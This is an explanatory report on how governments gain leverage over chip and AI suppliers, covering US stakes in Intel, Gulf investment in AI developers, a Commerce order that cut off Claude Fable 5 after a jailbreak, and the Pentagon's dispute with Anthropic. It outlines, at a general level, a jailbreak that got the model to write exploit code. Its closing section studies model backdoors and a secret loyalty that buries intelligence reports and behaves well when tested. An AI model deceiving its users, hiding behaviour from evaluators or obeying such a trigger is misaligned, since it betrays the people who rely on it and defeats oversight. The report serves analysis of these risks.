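The American stake in Intel is ten times larger in percentage terms and carries fewer rights. Intel described it as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, the Commerce Department must vote for the board's candidates and proposals, and against any that the board does not recommend.

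This mainly strengthens Intel's existing board. If every share votes, dissatisfied shareholders would normally need just over 50 percent to elect their own director. If the government's 10 percent must go to the board's candidate, they need to get that 50 percent from the remaining 90, which is about 56 percent of everyone else's votes (50 ÷ 90).

The government may vote as it likes on three kinds of proposals: those to break the agreement, those that would seriously impair Intel's ability to comply with it, and those that would end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception is potentially broad and could plausibly cover a shareholder proposal that Intel stop making chips for the American military.

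The government also has a warrant, which is a right to buy about 240.5 million more shares at a fixed price of $20 each. It lasts five years, but the government can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which manufactures chips. Intel's shares were worth about $55 in early November 2026, judging by the value of the government's holding given in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026). At that price, using the warrant would have given the government $13.3 billion of shares for $4.8 billion, leaving Intel's other shareholders about $8.5 billion worse off. The warrant would therefore make selling the foundries very expensive, although it does not let the government veto a sale.

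The Chinese state's director at the ByteDance subsidiary routinely sees information about its business. The US government holds ten times the percentage in Intel but agreed to go without that access. Both governments also regulate the companies they invest in, and their shareholdings don't reflect that power, so the difference in access doesn't mean that Washington has less leverage over Intel than Beijing has over ByteDance.

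### How Washington got the Intel shares

Intel had won up to about $11 billion in federal grants, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law meant to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. By March 2025 it had received about $2.2 billion. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, the Trump administration then held back the rest. Intel needed the money because its revenue was falling.

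On 7 August Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met him in the Oval Office four days later. Trump said afterwards that he had told Tan the United States "should be given 10% of Intel", and that Tan had said he would consider it (Hindustan Times' *Inside Intel’s Tricky Dance With Trump*). Trump dropped his demand that Tan resign.

A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, made the formal offer on 18 August. According to Intel's notes, he warned its chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports this from court documents first described by WIRED. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider what a friendly administration could do for it,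 including with customers. The minutes show that directors found the terms unattractive, but they approved the deal, and Intel signed it on 22 August.

The US government agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion that it had already awarded the company, in return for up to 433.3 million shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that the company received $5.7 billion when the deal closed on 27 August. The remaining $3.2 billion depends on Intel's work for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the US government. About 159 million of the shares went into escrow, to be released as Intel receives those payments. If Intel never earns some of the money, the government still gets half of the corresponding shares without paying for them.

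When the government became Intel's largest shareholder, it also gave up several contractual powers over how the company ran its factories. Commerce dropped the construction and production milestones attached to the original grants, its claim to part of the projects' cash flow, and most of its workforce rules. It kept limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign organisations. A September 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), includes the complaint that the money came with "no meaningful strings attached".

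The court documents suggest that Commerce had other ways to influence Intel, since it obtained the shares by controlling money the company needed and hinting at unspecified consequences. An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in March 2026, and the Commerce Department had the case moved to federal court the following month (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026). He alleges that the board gave in to extortion and that its lawyers had a conflict of interest because of free legal work promised to the president. Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* puts the value of that work at up to $100 million. Intel replies that its board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A hearing is due on 10 December 2026.

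Intel published the voting terms within days, but Shapiro's warning did not become public until June 2026, after a court unsealed parts of the complaint. For about ten months, a foreign customer could read that the stake was passive without knowing how the government had obtained it. Intel, which made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that having the government as a major shareholder might hurt its foreign business and expose it to other countries' subsidy laws. The EU is investigating the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech under such a law.

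### Later American stakes

The government has since bought into many other companies. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) traces this practice to the Intel deal. A Fortune investigation, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, counted 17 positions held through the Commerce Department, seven through Defense, six through the Development Finance Corporation and two through Energy. The companies include quantum computing firms and MP Materials, which mines rare earths.

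Fortune found no consolidated list of the US government's shareholdings. Only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to finance projects abroad, has clear legal authority to own shares. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly criticized the administration's "not very transparent" reading of the law. Most of the stakes are not secret, but a foreign buyer checking whether the US government part-owned a supplier would have to search several agencies' records and the companies' filings.

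The US government does not yet appear to own a stake in a leading AI developer, although officials have discussed it. In June 2026 Trump said his team would look into giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. According to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea with Trump in 2025. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks.

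The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company and had proposed that other American developers do the same (Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*). The shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays residents an annual dividend. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a 5 percent stake would have been worth about $43 billion.

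Foreign customers would want to know about voting rights and access to information, but the coverage concentrated on dividends. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at Forrester, expected European and Asian companies to reconsider whether American model providers were neutral. Some might overreact to a nonvoting stake, but they would still have a reasonable concern, because a government that profits when OpenAI does well would also be regulating OpenAI's competitors.

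### The American share of chip sales to China

Nvidia needs export licences to sell advanced chips in China, which gives the US government more direct leverage over the company than a small shareholding would. On 9 April 2025 officials restricted its H20 chip by letter, without issuing a general rule. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after the administration relented in July, pointed out that officials could keep making licences easier or harder to get as they bargained with Beijing.

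In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. That December the administration set a rate of 25 percent for Nvidia's more powerful H200. Under these terms the government would collect a share of revenue without owning stock or investing any money.

Export controls are supposed to stop sales that are too dangerous, but the treasury receives these payments only if officials approve the sale. Nvidia is also more likely to get a licence if the government benefits too. The payments may therefore give the company and the government some influence over each other.

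Paisner has also sued Nvidia's directors over the payments. Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed it would follow federal regulations and made no illegal agreement. The percentages are public, so this is not covert leverage, but a Chinese customer could reasonably wonder what else officials had asked for in exchange for a licence.

### Gulf money in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The Gulf states have money that AI developers need. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president.

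In October 2026 funds from the Emirates discussed investing as much as $10 billion in OpenAI, which was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A $10 billion investment would have bought only about 0.7 percent of the company but supplied a third of the minimum it sought. If OpenAI had no other investor ready to replace them, the funds would have had much more leverage from threatening to withdraw than from their votes.

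OpenAI later reduced its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. About $11 billion had arrived by 6 November, and a group of Emirati investors had joined the round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The article does not give the group's contribution or the rights attached to its shares. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that Tahnoon also chairs, is building a large data centre in the Emirates for OpenAI to use.

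Saudi Arabia has invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into a $20 billion funding round in February 2026. The investment made Humain a significant minority shareholder, although xAI's merger with SpaceX was expected to convert its stake into shares in a much larger company.

In an internal message that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company would struggle to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control, but he acknowledged that the unspoken promise of money in later rounds could give them some soft power. He proposed to find out how much they would invest without conditions and to refuse any conditions they later tried to add. This limit is sensible, but it would be hardest to keep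 when the company most needed the money.

Anthropic's share structure makes a formal takeover difficult. The company filed its *Form S-1* (2026) in October to offer shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company belonging to the seven founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so an investor who bought every ordinary share would have only 49.9 percent. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, will elect most of the board.

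Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold a separate class of shares that normally has no votes, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders' special share lapses after a transition period if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. These rules protect Anthropic from being outvoted, but they would not stop its managers from worrying about an investor they hoped would pay for the next data centre. Selling shares to the public would ease that problem by giving Anthropic another source of capital.

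### The undisclosed stake in World Liberty Financial

On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a contract to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by Trump's family and associates. The public learned of it about a year later, when the Wall Street Journal reported on company documents. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) puts the price at $500 million. It reports that $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million was to go to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Witkoff as one of the president's most prominent advisers.

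The buyer was Aryam Investment 1. EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture* (2026) reports that World Liberty spokesman David Wachsman confirmed the purchase to the New York Times, so the existence of the stake is well established. Crypto News Australia's *UAE-Backed Fund Bought 49% of Trump-Linked Crypto Firm*, a weaker source that draws on the Journal's investigation, adds that G42 executives received board seats.

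G42 wanted American AI chips, which the Biden administration had restricted. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to a framework that could let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The timing and secrecy are suspicious, but nobody has published a message or witness account showing that officials changed the policy because of the investment.

There were other reasons to change it. Nvidia wanted the sales, and the administration hoped to keep Huawei out of the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the same number of advanced chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for G42, which suggests that a country did not need a stake in World Liberty to get chips.

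World Liberty denied that the deal had anything to do with chip policy and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in it. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. Weiss (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly claimed his crypto companies create no conflicts of interest. The documents are compatible with these denials, because they show who was to be paid but not what the president knew. But the denials don't remove the conflict, because an official can have a financial interest in a decision without negotiating the payment.

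If the investment did buy influence, it was over the government that licenses Nvidia's exports, not over Nvidia. A World Liberty shareholder has no say in how Nvidia designs a chip and no access to its customers' data. The Emirates would benefit by getting permission to buy more chips. Nvidia would not have to know about the arrangement, and inspecting its products could not reveal it. Other countries competing for the same licences might be affected.

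### What investment screening examines

Many governments screen foreign investments for security risks. The interagency Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. The definition of control is broad and includes vetoes and informal alliances.

The committee can also review a minority stake in a company that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data if the stake brings a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions about the technology. These rules would cover a foreign stake like the Chinese state's 1 percent at ByteDance, despite its small size.

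Investment reviews generally do not cover a truly passive stake. A fund that bought 0.7 percent of OpenAI without special rights could fall outside review and still be the investor OpenAI most wanted in its next funding round. Ordinary loans also tend to fall outside review unless the lender gets shareholder-like rights or the borrower is close to default. An advance payment from a large customer buys no shares, but it could make a supplier just as dependent. The loan from Alibaba's subsidiary to Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate shows how such financing can matter without changing who owns the borrower's shares.

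Screening also depends on knowing who the investor is. Crypto AG's bearer shares and Liechtenstein shell companies hid its owners even from the Swiss police, so a form asking for the buyer's name would probably not have exposed them. And screening is meant to protect a country from foreign investors, so the American screening committee has no reason to protect a European ministry from the US government's own stake in Intel.

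Crypto AG remains the documented example of state owners secretly changing what a supplier sold. The filings and court documents about Intel concern money, votes and control of its factories, and the reports on Gulf investors concern the sums they offered. None of these sources describes a shareholder asking for a hidden change to a chip or a model. Crypto AG's owners could arrange such changes because they held the whole company, chose its managers and placed their own adviser among its engineers. A government with 10 percent of Intel and no director has none of these advantages. A legal order or a large contract would probably help it alter a product more than its shares would.

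## Claude Fable 5: a government order that cut off a model's users

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest AI models for every customer worldwide because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. The government owned no shares in the company and had published no rule about the models. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had also tried to use its power as a buyer to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its models. That dispute is still in court.

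### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export".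 The order therefore covered, for example, a Canadian engineer working in Texas, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. Online services rarely know their customers' citizenship, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check it in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans in the United States, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's other models kept working.

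### What the government was worried about

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had earlier described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Such requests are hard to police because programmers make them every day and an attacker could use the same answer.

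Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, cutting off access to Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But the results come from the company that wanted the order lifted, and Commerce did not release its own evaluation.

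Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. Members asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the dispute and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers had reached that view before the government sent the letter.

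The administration also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### What an is-informed letter is

The Commerce Department usually restricts exports by publishing a rule that applies to every company. It can also send a single company a private "is-informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for exports that the published rules would otherwise allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department does not publish the letters, but it often follows them with a public restriction.

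A letter is also quicker than a rule because fewer officials have to agree to it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before sending a letter. BIS did not conduct an interagency review in this case.

Anthropic announced this letter the same evening, and reporters and lawyers soon obtained copies. In mid-June, Bullock (2026) noted in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* that he had read the letter but that it was not yet public. Anthropic could hardly have kept the order secret, because it could comply only by turning off a product that people were using. A letter that named one or two foreign buyers would be much easier to hide. The supplier could refuse to sell to them without giving a reason, and the buyers might never learn that the government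 was involved.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

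Both grounds assume that letting a customer use a model is a kind of export. When someone abroad sends Fable 5 a prompt, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer goes to the customer. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that remote use of software was not an export if the customer did not receive the software's source code or underlying technology. BIS still had these opinions on its website when it sent the letter, and Congress had not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to control remote use.

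Commerce also stretched the rule about military intelligence in its letter, using a provision concerning particular countries to require licences for every foreigner, including citizens of American allies. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported ability to support cyberattacks gave the government some factual basis for its fears. An attacker who can get the model to write the attack does not need a copy of the weights. That risk is a good reason for Congress to extend export law to remote use, but it does not show that existing law already covered it.

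Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government over the order in Washington on 23 June (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)), arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether it was lawful.

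### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. The State of AI, citing Reuters, reports that the list contained more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic said they were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 was still unavailable.

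He withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a third letter, seen by Reuters, that set out what Anthropic had agreed to do. The company would look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

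Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will inform officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic presented these commitments as an expansion of nearly two years of cooperation, but Lutnick's letter made at least part of that cooperation a condition of selling the models abroad.

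The dispute also changed the product. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. The government therefore influenced what Anthropic sold to customers everywhere, although Anthropic told them about the change.

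### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

The Pentagon had already tried to influence Anthropic through procurement. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had special versions called Claude Gov. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

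Anthropic's contract terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for purposes such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce these limits by technical means. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing laws were not written for the surveillance AI would make possible.

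In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other federal agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic provide its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

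On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. A few days later he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

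The designation under one of these laws relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. He warned that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not explain how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems. In court the government backed away from this part of its case and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

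The Pentagon would have had more reason to worry if it had used Claude as an ordinary remote service. Fable 5's customers used the model that way, and in June an order from the same government cut them off within hours.

The Pentagon's side still has a serious argument, which Thayer (2026) makes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*: the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. An Anthropic executive had also alarmed the Pentagon and its contractor by questioning Claude's use in a particular operation. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon before the ban that the company didn't object to that use, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. The Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so, but it had a much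 weaker case for punishing Anthropic's dealings with other customers.

### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results. The two laws involved define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the defence code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

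On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on the defence code and on most of its other claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising the government's views, and had denied it a fair process. The judge noted that on 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about their contract talks, saying "we are very close here". His apparent readiness to sign a contract makes it hard to believe he thought the company would sabotage the armed forces.

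The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, within the meaning of the act, by training it not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic's motives were irrelevant because the act concerns what a supplier does to its product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. In the California case, undisputed evidence showed that Claude could not be updated like ordinary software. Anthropic would have to train a replacement, and the Pentagon would test it before use.

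All the main AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them that sells to the government. That reasoning gives officials a powerful threat when they negotiate over what a model will do. Foreign customers would not necessarily notice the result, because a developer can make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did. But a smaller developer might prefer to sell everyone the same model.

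Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into "one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* The designation remains in force for federal contractors, despite the ruling in California.

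### Government access before release

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government certain models before anyone else outside the company. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. The arrangement is voluntary and applies to models above a classified capability threshold, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

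Early testing could find a dangerous ability while the developer can still act on it. There are also sensible reasons to keep the threshold secret. A published list of tests might show foreign governments which kinds of attack most worry American officials, and a developer could adjust its model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy prevents customers from knowing whether the threshold covers a model they use, or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

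Developers may not feel free to refuse. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the process in the executive order. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that this was not quite the process he thought best.

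A government with early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws could also get a head start in exploiting them. American agencies could search foreign products for weaknesses weeks before foreign defenders had the same tool. The NSA reportedly started using an earlier Mythos model in April, but no published evidence shows that any agency has used preview access this way. China's rule on reporting software flaws raises a similar concern.

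### The EU's published powers

The European Union can also examine AI models, but it does so under a public law, the AI Act. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance with the act or to investigate serious risks. The office can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and a developer that refuses can face a fine.

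The EU's main threshold is public too. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The measure is crude, since a model trained with less computing power might be better at cyberattacks, but a customer can at least read the rule and argue that it is wrong.

However, officials can use even published powers out of public view. They must protect the trade secrets they obtain, so a customer may not learn that the AI Office has examined a model or what it found. Hurel also points out that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", which the code does not define.

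### What a foreign customer can learn

| Power | What a customer could find out | What it could not find out, or learned only from leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 export order | That the model was gone, when, and which department was responsible | The text of the letters, the full list of approved partners, the government's evaluation |
| Pentagon designation | Hegseth's demand and, through the lawsuits, the memo and emails | How the Pentagon intended to use Claude in military operations |
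| US pre-release access | That the scheme exists, and how long it can last | The threshold and the results of the tests |
| EU Articles 91 and 92 | The legal grounds, the officials' powers and the main threshold | Trade secrets and possibly the results of an evaluation |

The Fable cutoff was therefore not covert. Customers knew at once that they had lost the model, and by the next day a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. They had little reason to expect the cutoff, because BIS had told companies for years that remote access was not an export. They had relied on a published interpretation of the law, which changed without warning, but nobody had hidden a power from them.

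The terms on which access returned are closer to covert leverage. A foreign company can learn from the published summaries that Anthropic will report malicious activity to the US government, but not what counts as malicious or how much customer data a report may contain. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It announced this policy, but the stored prompts can be useful to others, including any agency that can obtain them with a Section 702 directive. A security team testing its own network might send prompts that resemble an attacker's, and might never know if Anthropic reported it by mistake.

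### Real risks and private bargains

Supporters of these powers can point to a real danger. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A government that learns of a possible way around such a model's safeguards can't always spend months writing a rule, and some of its evidence may be secret. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

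Critics mostly accept the danger but object to how officials responded. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy in private letters to individual companies. Hurel argues that a developer negotiating its terms alone is in a weak position, especially if the Pentagon has just called it a supply-chain risk, and that shared public standards would make pressure easier to resist. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent process set out in law.

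The critics have the stronger case. The need for speed can explain why Commerce acted by letter on 12 June, but not why the public had to learn the conditions for restoring access from letters that officials had not published. The order also did not fit the stated concern very well, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The California court's later finding that officials had retaliated against the company in February and March makes this more plausible. But Amazon had made a genuine report, the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, and Commerce withdrew the order within three weeks. No published document shows that Lutnick was retaliating, so the claim is an inference from motive.

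### How other governments responded

Before the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch". The European Commission has proposed a plan for technological sovereignty that includes support for European AI tools and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced they would help design a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

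Such projects take years and may not produce a model as good as the American ones. In the meantime, some suppliers offer legal promises, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it told its European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise might help against an order that took effect in a few months. But Anthropic had to comply with the government's letter the same evening, and a lawsuit could not have restored the model by Monday.

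Downloading an open-weight model is a quicker alternative. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. The US government could not switch off those copies by sending a letter, but Singapore has to trust a developer under Chinese law instead.

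## Models with a hidden loyalty: what tests have found

Singapore can run Qwen on its own computers, but Alibaba decided how the model would behave before publishing it. A government with leverage over a developer could have it change how a model treats foreign users before release. Public tests of Chinese models have found political bias, refusals and, for some users, less secure code, but they have not shown that a government secretly arranged any of these.

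### Three ways a model could favour a state

Suppose a foreign ministry uses a model to read a thousand intelligence reports a day and choose fifty for its analysts. Someone has made the model play down reports about one country, which wants to hide its military preparations. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes between a consistent political bias, a backdoor that responds to a trigger, and a secret loyalty. The analysts would see something different in each case.

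A model with a consistent bias would always rank reports about the country too low. Analysts could expose this by taking a report of tanks moving towards a border, changing only the country's name, and checking whether the ranking changed. Banerjee and Aarne consider bias the least worrying possibility because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. Evaluators would still need to think of testing the model on that country.

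A model with a backdoor would rank reports fairly until a trigger appeared, such as the name of a particular naval base, and would then leave out reports that mentioned the base. A test that changed the country's name in a report about tanks would not reveal the backdoor, because the report would not contain the trigger. Analysts who later found the missing reports might think they had been left out by mistake. Banerjee and Aarne say that such backdoors are already technically feasible.

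A model with a secret loyalty would not need a fixed trigger, because it would infer what helped the country. It might rank reports accurately for months and then bury the one that warned of an attack. Or it might choose the right report but summarise it so blandly that nobody read further. If it detected a test, it could behave perfectly. The analysts would see a good model that made occasional errors, and the only thing those errors had in common might be that they helped the country. Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme like this, but might acquire them soon.

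In all three cases, someone intended the behaviour. A model can also play down reports about a country because its training data did, and its answers might look the same as those of a model made to do so on purpose.

### Political bias in Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It included 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI checked how often the answers repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). CAISI's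 headline finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American ones, though the ratio for V3.1 in English was about two.

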